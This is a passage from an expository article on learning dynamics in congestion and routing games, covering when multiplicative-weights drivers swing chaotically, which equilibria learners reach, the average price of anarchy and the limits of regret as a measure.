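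The theorem guarantees only local stability below the threshold, which is a limitation when costs are steep. For p = 4 the threshold is 8, and the swing u of a two-day cycle solves artanh(u) = a(u + u³)/8, which already has nonzero solutions when a is about 6.7. With a = 7.5, drivers who start at a 60 to 40 split settle at the equilibrium, but drivers who start at 70 to 30 end up in a cycle where 96% of them share one road each day and the average cost is 13 times the optimum. A single day of unusual traffic, such as a road closure, could therefore move the system from the equilibrium to the cycle.

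The equilibrium is unstable when η times the congestion part of the equilibrium cost is above 2/p. Suppose both roads have the cost 1 + 0.15 · (x/K)⁴ used in the learning guarantees, and each takes 20 minutes when empty. With both roads at capacity, congestion adds 3 minutes, and the equilibrium is unstable if drivers reduce their odds of choosing a road by more than about 15% for each extra minute of delay. At twice that traffic, congestion adds 48 minutes, and the equilibrium is unstable even if drivers reduce those odds by just over 1% per minute.

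The fixed 20 minutes also limits how much longer trips can become. When traffic is at capacity, the usual trip takes 23 minutes and a trip with everyone on one road takes 68, so the ratio of the two cannot exceed 3. At twice that traffic, a trip with everyone on one road would take 13 hours, but people would stay home long before delays reached that level.

### Other learning rules

Several rules similar to multiplicative weights update also produce these swings, which matters because drivers do not literally multiply probabilities. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) studies a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights update. Under these rules, each driver picks the probabilities that minimise total past cost plus a penalty for putting too much weight on one road. Unless the two roads are identical, every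 rule in the class studied becomes unstable and eventually chaotic when the population is large enough, whatever the fixed step size. The paper also describes games in which a stable equilibrium and chaos coexist.

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* finds Li-Yorke chaos under gradient descent, which moves the share in proportion to the cost difference. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) finds this chaos among agents who switch after comparing strategies.

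Small changes in a learning rule can still make a large difference. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares multiplicative weights with a model of natural selection and a model in which players imitate others who do better. All three become the same process as the time between updates shrinks to zero, but the paper shows that they can behave very differently when players update in discrete rounds, even in simple congestion games.

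Palaiopanos and colleagues found an even closer pair of rules. If players multiply each probability by 1 − ε · cost instead of (1 − ε)^cost, the expected potential falls in every round, and play converges to an equilibrium in any congestion game whose rest points are isolated. This holds for every constant step size that keeps the factor positive, so ε must be less than one divided by the largest possible cost. On two identical roads whose cost equals their load, this cap is 1/N, while the exponential rule is stable up to η = 4/N. A large population therefore has to react weakly under either rule, and in this game the cap explains much of the first rule's better behaviour.

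Forgetting has a mixed effect. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, found that chaos can disappear when drivers give less weight to older costs. If drivers remember only yesterday, for example, then the busier a road was, the fewer drivers take it today. Each road's share of drivers on every second day therefore moves steadily in one direction, so traffic can only settle or repeat every two days.

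But forgetting also makes the equilibrium on identical roads easier to destabilise. If each day's cost difference counts half as much as the next day's, the threshold falls from a = 8 to a = 6, or to 4 if drivers remember only yesterday. Drivers with long memories weigh a single bad day against many others, so they overreact less.

### Drivers who learn at different speeds

The map assumes that everybody reacts equally strongly and starts with the same probabilities. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, remove both assumptions. Drivers of type i make up a fraction μ_i of the population and have their own value a_i and starting share x_i. All types respond to the same total traffic.

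There are then infinitely many equilibria, because only the total share on road 1 has to equal b. The starting shares and learning speeds determine the single equilibrium that the drivers can reach. Bielawski and colleagues proved that the drivers reach it if all types learn slowly enough. If all types learn fast enough and the roads differ, the system is chaotic. In every case the average total share converges to b, though the average for a single type can be quite different.

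The calculation for small deviations shows what diversity does. If D is the deviation of the total share from b, the next day's deviation is

D′ = [1 − (the sum over i of μ_i · a_i · x_i(1 − x_i))] · D,

so the equilibrium is stable when the sum is below 2. Slow learners therefore help only in proportion to their numbers. In the main example of Bielawski and colleagues, half the drivers learn three times as fast as the other half, and b = 0.3. The equilibrium loses stability when the average of the two a values is about 9.1, compared with 9.5 for identical drivers. The mixture is slightly less stable because the fast learners are also the ones closer to an even choice between the roads.

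Firm habits help much more, because x_i(1 − x_i) is close to zero for a driver who nearly always takes the same road. For example, if there are two identical roads and 40% of drivers almost always take road 1, 40% almost always take road 2, and 20% are undecided, the threshold rises from a = 8 to about 40.

Bielawski and colleagues also simulated 999 types with a_i between 6 and 42 and found irregular play that did not die out. Diversity in learning speed alone therefore does not smooth out the swings. In the example with two types, the average cost was always above the equilibrium cost once the equilibrium became unstable, but it did not rise steadily with learning speed, and some chaotic play cost less than the regular cycles.

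### Whether large regret settles the matter

These results do not contradict the theorems about learning players. The theorems' bound on average cost includes a regret term, which does not vanish when the step size is fixed. Chotibut and colleagues calculate this regret as N · Var(x) per day. Dividing it by the equilibrium cost N · b(1 − b) gives exactly the excess in the formula for the average cost, so all of the extra cost is regret.

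The reply also raises the question of whether drivers would indefinitely follow a rule that does worse than ignoring all information. On identical roads with a = 10 and a usual trip of 20 minutes, drivers in the two-day cycle spend an average of 30 minutes on the road. Any of them could average 20 by always taking the same road, and a driver who noticed the pattern and took the road that was crowded the day before would need only 6. It is hard to believe that drivers would keep following the rule in a two-day cycle, which is easy to notice, but it is more plausible when traffic is irregular and both roads look equally good on average.

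Chotibut and colleagues answer that smaller steps do not solve the problem. They consider quickly shrinking steps artificial, because drivers soon hardly learn at all, and think a more realistic model would put a lower limit on the step size. Their results hold for any fixed step size, but only if the population is large enough. With a step size of 2^(−100), reaching the threshold of 8 requires about 10³¹ drivers, so the theorem matters in practice only when η times the congestion delay is not small.

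Their argument about growing populations is stronger. Under the stability condition, a population that grows in proportion to √t can offset a step size of 1/√t forever. This growth slows from 41% in the second year to 5% in the eleventh and 1% in the fifty-first. A city that grows by a steady percentage each year would eventually outpace it, though new roads could offset the growth. Few drivers learn for fifty years, however, and turnover may matter more. People who have just moved to a city are still taking large steps, so the average step size in the population does not shrink to zero even if each driver's does.

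*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* considers the opposite reply, that drivers could use a good fixed step size. On two identical roads with cost xᵖ, convergence near the equilibrium is fastest at step size a = 2ᵖ/p, half the stability threshold. Piliouras and colleagues object that selfish drivers don't know enough to choose this step size and don't coordinate to tune it.

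This objection is fair if drivers react to delay in minutes. It is weaker if they react to delay relative to their usual trip, since the threshold depends only on η times the usual congestion cost. For a driver who lowers a road's odds by 3% whenever it is 10% slower than usual, that product is 0.3, whatever the population. This is below the threshold of 0.5 for p = 4, and also below 0.41, where two-day cycles first appear. Such drivers need to know how long the trip normally takes, and commuters do. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether drivers in a growing city react more strongly to jams as they get longer in minutes, or about as strongly as before because longer jams have become normal there.

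A central service can also avoid the instability. *Routing in an Uncertain World* (2022) studies a system that recommends routes to all drivers and observes only the resulting costs. With exponential weights, its recommendations converge to equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T. An adaptive version reaches 1/T² when the costs do not fluctuate, without knowing the cost functions or any other parameter in advance. This addresses the complaint that tuning requires unobtainable knowledge, but only where one system chooses the step size for all drivers.

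### Simulations and real traffic

Most of the evidence for persistent swings comes from theorems and simulations. Bielawski and colleagues relate their 2025 results to the El Farol bar problem, a model by the economist Brian Arthur in which people want to go to a bar only if fewer than about 60% of the others do. In simulations, attendance never settles, but its average stays at the equilibrium level, as it does in the map. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2018), Sanders, Farmer and Galla studied games with randomly drawn payoffs and found that the range of parameters for which learning settles down shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. This is less surprising than chaos in congestion games, because players in random games often have conflicting interests, whereas every driver in a congestion game gains if the traffic spreads out.

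Traffic data show little sign of large daily swings. Cominetti and colleagues' Thursday-morning car counts from Dublin stayed close to a Poisson distribution with a single mean. A two-day cycle would split the counts into two clusters, because successive Thursdays are an odd number of days apart and so fall on alternate days of the cycle. Monnot and colleagues estimated that the cost for student commuters in Singapore was at most 1.22 times the optimum, which also makes swings like those at a = 10 unlikely.

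Neither study tests the model directly. A study of one road in Dublin provides little evidence about pairs of roads that drivers regard as close substitutes, where the swings should be largest. Drivers with no good alternative have x_i close to 0 or 1, and the formula for mixed populations then predicts stable traffic even if the other drivers react strongly.

The assumptions fit software better than people, because devices running the same rule react equally strongly and at the same time. Chotibut and colleagues cite the wireless simulations by Appavoo and colleagues in support. But the slow stabilisation in those simulations could also come from steps that are too small, so it does not show that the devices were overreacting.

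## Whether learning reaches the worst equilibria

Drivers who react strongly can swing between two roads forever. Drivers who adjust in small enough steps settle in atomic congestion games, but these games often have several equilibria with very different travel times. A bound on the worst equilibrium may therefore describe an outcome that learners almost never reach.

### Why learners stop tossing coins

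Take again the two drivers who toss coins to choose between two identical roads, where each road's cost equals its load. Now suppose that driver 1 takes road 1 with probability 1/2 + a and driver 2 takes it with probability 1/2 + b, where a and b are small. For driver 1, road 1 has a higher expected cost than road 2 by 2b. If both drivers learn these expected costs and use multiplicative weights with a small step size η, the next day's values are approximately

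a′ = a − ηb/2 and b′ = b − ηa/2.

The sum a + b shrinks by a factor of 1 − η/2 each day, but the difference a − b grows by a factor of 1 + η/2. With η = 0.1, if two drivers start out taking a given road with probabilities 51% and 50%, then after about 100 days they favor different roads, each taking their preferred one about 90% of the time. Only drivers who start with exactly the same probabilities converge to choosing by coin toss.

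An equilibrium in which everybody randomises only requires each player to be indifferent between their actions. Drivers who wanted to meet on the same road would be just as indifferent when everyone chose by coin toss. The drivers also get no benefit from their shared interest in spreading out when they toss coins. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves that when any number of players randomise evenly over identical roads, each player's expected cost equals their minmax cost against opponents who randomise independently.

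Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009) proved a general result based on this instability in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*. They call an equilibrium weakly stable if, whenever one randomising player commits to one of the actions they use, every other randomising player remains indifferent. Coin tossing is not weakly stable, because once one driver commits to road 1, the other prefers road 2. They proved that in every congestion game, multiplicative weights with small steps leads the distribution of play to the set of weakly stable equilibria. Players can use different step sizes if all of them are small enough.

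Every pure equilibrium is weakly stable, and so are a few mixed ones. Suppose the two roads cost x and 2x, and driver 1 always takes the first. Driver 2 then has a cost of 2 on either road and can randomise, while driver 1 has no reason to move. This depends on an exact tie. If the second road costs 2.01x, both drivers always take the first. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that such ties have probability zero when each road's cost is drawn at random and independently, so almost all games have only pure weakly stable equilibria.

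### The load-balancing comparison

The difference is largest in the game that Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used to introduce the price of anarchy. Players choose machines, and the social cost is the load on the busiest one. Suppose 100 players choose among 100 identical machines, and each machine's cost equals its load.

In every pure equilibrium, each machine has one player, so the maximum load is 1. If every player picks a machine at random, the expected maximum load is about 4.2.

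Correlated equilibria can be much worse than mixed ones. Suppose there are 100 players and 100 machines, and a mediator sends ten random players to one random machine and each of the other 90 to a machine of their own. A player who obeys has an expected load of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 on their machine, while one who moves to a different machine has an expected load of about 1.99. Nobody gains by disobeying, yet the busiest machine always has a load of 10. With n players and n machines, the crowd can have about √n players, whereas the expected maximum load is of order log n / log log n in the mixed equilibrium where players choose machines at random. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the gap between correlated and mixed equilibria in this game as exponential.

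Learners who use multiplicative weights with small steps end up on separate machines from almost every starting point, so both bad cases disappear. The gain is much smaller when the social cost is the sum of players' costs, because the average cost is then only 1.99 with random choice and 1.9 with the mediator, compared with 1 at the optimum.

### The equilibria that attain 5/2

This does not settle whether learning reaches the equilibria that attain the 5/2 bound, because they are pure and so weakly stable. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* examines two of them, one in the three-player game with short and long actions and the other in the network with four drivers and three towns.

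In the three-player game, the potential depends only on how many players take the short action.

| Players on the short action | Potential | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the equilibrium that attains 5/2) | 12 | 15 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 (the optimum) | 6 | 6 |

Learning with small steps lowers the expected potential, and the bad equilibrium has the highest value. Let q_1, q_2 and q_3 be the probabilities that the players take the short action. The long action then costs player 1 more than the short one by

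2q_2 + 2q_3,

and the same holds for the other two players with the indices exchanged. The difference is zero only if both opponents are certain to take the long action. If either gives the short action any chance at all, it is strictly better, so learners who start with some weight on both actions move towards the optimum.

The proof of the bound shows why its worst case is fragile. The ratio reaches 5/2 only if every line of the proof holds with equality, so each player must be indifferent between their equilibrium action and their action in the social optimum. The bad equilibrium therefore resembles a mixed equilibrium, although nobody randomises. The expected potential is linear in each player's own probability, so around a point where everyone is indifferent, any curvature comes from several players changing their probabilities together. The potential must then rise in some directions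 and fall in others, which makes the point a saddle. In the three-player game, all the upward directions would require negative probabilities.

The upward directions exist in the four-driver game. The potential is 8 at the bad equilibrium, 4 at the optimum and 9 at two even more crowded outcomes. The paper proves that the bad equilibrium in this game is unstable under the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, and that almost no starting point leads to it under smoother rules such as gradient descent.

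A short calculation gives a stronger result for multiplicative weights. Let q_1 to q_4 be the probabilities that the drivers from u to v, u to w, v to w and w to v take their direct roads. The extra costs of their roundabout routes are

2q_2 − q_3 + 2q_4, 2q_1 + 2q_3 − q_4, 2q_2 − q_1 and 2q_1 − q_2.

Each day, the log odds of a driver taking the direct road rise by η times that driver's extra cost. The sum of the four drivers' log odds, with the first two drivers counted twice, therefore rises by η(5q_1 + 5q_2 + 2q_3 + 2q_4), which is always positive. Converging to the bad equilibrium would require all four log odds to fall towards minus infinity, so drivers who start with some weight on both routes never converge to it, whatever the step size.

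Players can still take a long time to move away from a bad equilibrium. If the three players in the first game each start with a 1% chance of the short action and use η = 0.1, they need about 250 rounds to bring it to 50%, and for most of that time their total cost is close to 5/2 of the optimum. Progress is slow at first because the short action initially costs only 0.04 less than the long one, which costs 5. Learning can be much slower in larger games. *Follow the Regularized Leader Does Not Converge in Constrained Optimization* (2026) cites exponential lower bounds by Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues for potential games, covering the family of rules that includes multiplicative weights. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) notes that finding an equilibrium of a potential game to exponentially fine precision is probably hard for any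 algorithm.

### Stable equilibria close to 5/2

An upper bound remains true when its worst case is unstable, so the question is whether a smaller bound would hold for stable equilibria. It would not. Suppose that the short action in the three-player game carries a small extra fixed cost δ. At the bad equilibrium, every player now strictly prefers the long action, so learners who start close enough will converge to it. The ratio is

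15/(6 + 3δ),

which is 2.38 for δ = 0.1 and approaches 5/2 as δ shrinks.

With a larger extra cost δ, more starting points lead to the bad equilibrium, but the ratio is lower. If all three players start with the same probability q of the short action, they end there only if q is below δ/4, or 2.5% for δ = 0.1. If they start with independent random probabilities, the share of starting points that lead there is roughly proportional to δ³. For a common q drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the average ratio is at most 1.17 for any δ.

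*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* concludes from such examples that worst-case bounds have little to do with how learners typically behave. This is fair when starting points are random, but people usually start from habits. If the short routes opened only last month, all three drivers would start with q close to zero, and a small extra cost on those routes could keep them on the long ones permanently.

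The learning rule matters too. *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* (2016) points out that no-regret play in general does not select among equilibria, and neither do players who switch one at a time to a better action. Both can end at the worst equilibrium. In the original three-player game, players who switch only for a strict gain never leave the bad equilibrium if they start there. It is one of eight possible outcomes, so if the initial outcome is chosen at random, they start there one time in eight.

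Some inefficient equilibria attract every learner. When the roads cost x and 2.01x, for example, two drivers always end up sharing the first.

### The average price of anarchy

Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, proposed a measure that accounts for starting points. They draw every player's initial probabilities uniformly at random and let the players learn by the replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. The average price of anarchy is the expected social cost of the equilibrium they reach, divided by the optimal social cost. Each equilibrium's weight is therefore the share of starting points that lead to it, which is zero for unstable equilibria. The measure lies between the ratio for the best equilibrium and the price of anarchy.

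The definition requires each starting point to lead to a single equilibrium. A falling potential shows only that play approaches a set of equilibria, and play might keep drifting along that set. Panageas and Piliouras proved that in congestion games with affine costs, play always converges to a single point.

The calculation is easiest in a coordination game. Two players each receive 2 if both choose B, 1 if both choose A, and nothing if they choose differently. With payoffs, the ratio is the optimal welfare divided by the welfare reached. In the worst equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability 2/3 and receives 2/3 on average, so the price of anarchy is 3. Let x and y be the two players' probabilities of choosing A. Under the replicator dynamics,

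[2 ln x + ln(1 − x)] − [2 ln y + ln(1 − y)]

never changes. At the mixed equilibrium it is zero, so any path that ends there must keep it at zero throughout. The paths that do so form a curve, and this curve separates the starting points that lead to A from those that lead to B. For example, if one player starts with a 90% chance of A, both end at A only if the other starts above about 35%. The region that leads to B covers 73.6% of all starting points, so the average price of anarchy is 2/(0.736 · 2 + 0.264 · 1), or about 1.15.

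If B is worth 10 instead of 2, the price of anarchy rises to 11. But the average price of anarchy is at most 1.09, because less than a tenth of the starting points lead to A. The table gives bounds from Panageas and Piliouras, where w is the value of the better choice when the worse one is worth 1.

| Game | Worst equilibrium | Average over starting points |
|---|---|---|
| N players on N identical machines, busiest machine | Order log N / log log N | 1 |
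| Equal players, machines with linear costs, busiest machine | At least order log N / log log N | At most 3/2, and 1 for almost all cost functions |
| Two players coordinating, total payoff | Order w | At most 1.21 |
| One central player coordinating with any number of others, total payoff | Order w | At most 1.42 |

The results for machines depend on measuring cost by the busiest machine. With costs x and 2.01x, sharing the first machine gives a highest cost of 2, which is optimal, but a total cost 33% above the optimum. Every starting point leads to this outcome, so the average price of anarchy for the total cost is also 1.33.

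The measure also depends on the learning rule and the distribution of starting points, both of which Panageas and Piliouras treat as parameters. It is undefined when play cycles or becomes chaotic, and they leave open how to extend it to such cases.

### Costs with a negative constant

The example of two roads with cost x − 0.99 has a price of anarchy of 51, but in its bad equilibrium each driver picks a road by coin toss. Learners move away from that equilibrium, so the average price of anarchy is 1. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* also gives a game in which the bad equilibrium is pure and stable.

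Four roads are arranged in a two-by-two grid. Player 1 chooses the top or bottom row, player 2 chooses the left or right column, and each uses both roads in their choice, so they always share exactly one road. A road costs 0.25 if only one player uses it. If both use it, the cost to each is 10.75 on the top-left or bottom-right road, 9.75 on the top-right road and 0.75 on the bottom-left road. The table gives each player's total cost.

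| | Player 2 picks left | Player 2 picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks top | 11 | 10 |
| Player 1 picks bottom | 1 | 11 |

Top right is an equilibrium, since either player would incur a cost of 11 by switching alone. Bottom left is an equilibrium and the optimum, so the ratio is 10. Replacing the 10 with a larger number w and the 11s with w + 1 makes the ratio w. All the costs are affine, positive and increasing at loads of 1 and 2, but their constant terms are negative. For example, the top-right road has cost 9.5x − 9.25.

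The sign of the constant limits how much drivers can slow each other down, though the paper presents it as an algebraic detail that means nothing to the players. With nonnegative constants, a second user can at most double a road's cost, while here the top-right road becomes 39 times as costly. A cost of about 0.25 · x^5.3 has the same values at loads of 1 and 2, so the players could not tell the two costs apart. The bounds for steep polynomials are also very large, so the high ratio reflects severe congestion and not just the way the cost is written.

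Limiting the size of the negative constant restores a finite bound on the price of anarchy. In the paper's example of a realistic negative constant, a machine needs 1 second for one task and 2 more for each further task, including set-up time, so x users each face a cost of 2x − 1. If every resource's cost is a nonnegative multiple of 2x − 1 plus a nonnegative constant, the smoothness inequality holds with λ = 13/5 and μ = 2/5, so the price of anarchy is at most 13/3, or about 4.3. The bound grows without limit only as a lone user's cost becomes negligible compared with the delay that a second user adds. Someone who fits lines to traffic data can check how close the fitted costs come to that case.

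### Adding a constant to every cost

The paper's related point about constants is harder to answer. In the game on the square with w = 2, the two equilibria cost each player 1 and 2, and learners reach them from 73.6% and 26.4% of starting points. The average price of anarchy is 1.26, and it stays below 2 for every w. Subtracting 0.99 from each player's cost in every outcome changes neither the players' incentives nor their path from any starting point, and it keeps all road costs positive if the lone user's cost is set suitably. But the equilibria then cost 0.01 and 1.01, and the average price of anarchy is about 27. Adding 10 to the original costs instead makes it about 1.02. In all three versions, the average cost per player is 0.26 higher than necessary.

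So the ratio depends on more than behaviour. It is meaningful when costs have a natural zero, as with travel time, where 20 minutes of unavoidable driving are a real part of the total. It means little when an analyst has inferred costs from people's choices, since choices reveal only differences between costs. In that case the loss in minutes, or regret, is the better measure because adding a constant to costs does not change it.

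However, no measure of total cost can be calculated from behaviour alone. Suppose that in the game with two identical roads, road 1 runs past both drivers' houses, and each driver suffers a noise cost of 3 when the other drives on it. This cost does not depend on the driver's own choice, so both behave as before and learn to take different roads. The driver on road 1 then has a cost of 1 and the other a cost of 4, for a total of 5. The optimum is now for both to take road 2, at a total cost of 4. Somebody who saw only the traffic could not know this, whether they calculated a ratio, an average or a difference.

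### No-regret play with dominated actions

The bounds for learning players cover every coarse correlated equilibrium, including some that look absurd. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* gives an example in which two drivers choose between two roads. Each road's cost equals its load, and each driver can add a pointless loop that always costs 0.4. Adding the loop is strictly dominated, since leaving it out saves 0.4 whatever the other driver does.

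Suppose the drivers swap roads every day, never meet, and always drive the loop. Each has a cost of 1.4 a day, whereas always taking the same road without the loop would have cost 1.5 on average. Both drivers therefore have negative regret, although they play a dominated action every day. Regret compares their play only with a single fixed action, and the saving from taking turns exceeds the cost of the loop.

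The paper also constructs no-regret rules that produce this pattern. Each driver stores a private schedule and the costs to expect each day. If the observed costs differ from these, the driver switches permanently to an ordinary no-regret rule, which keeps regret low against any opponent. When both drivers follow their schedules, neither switches, and average regret shrinks at the fast rate of 1/T.

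These rules work like the trigger strategies of repeated games, and someone must hand out matching schedules in advance. The paper calls them "adversarially selected". Multiplicative weights cannot behave this way, because each day it multiplies the odds of choosing a road with the loop over the same road without it by e^(−0.4η), whatever the other driver does. With η = 0.1, the odds fall a hundredfold in about 115 days.

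The example does not weaken the bound on social cost either. Each driver's cost is 1.4, which is well within 5/2 times the optimum and less than the 1.5 they would each incur by tossing coins, even though coin tossing uses no dominated action. But the example shows that low regret is weak evidence of sensible play.

A stricter standard, swap regret, compares a player's cost with what it would have been if they had replaced one action with another every time they used it. The drivers on the loop have a swap regret of 0.4 a day, so a learning rule that makes swap regret vanish would exclude their behavior. But vanishing swap regret does not guarantee that play settles. The paper describes a game with six players and two actions each in which the replicator dynamics are chaotic while swap regret vanishes at the rate 1/T. The chaos requires three pairs of players to start with exactly matching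 probabilities, and in simulations, differences of about 0.00001 sent the players into one of several cycles instead. In congestion games with affine costs, the convergence theorem of Panageas and Piliouras rules out both chaos and cycles under these dynamics.
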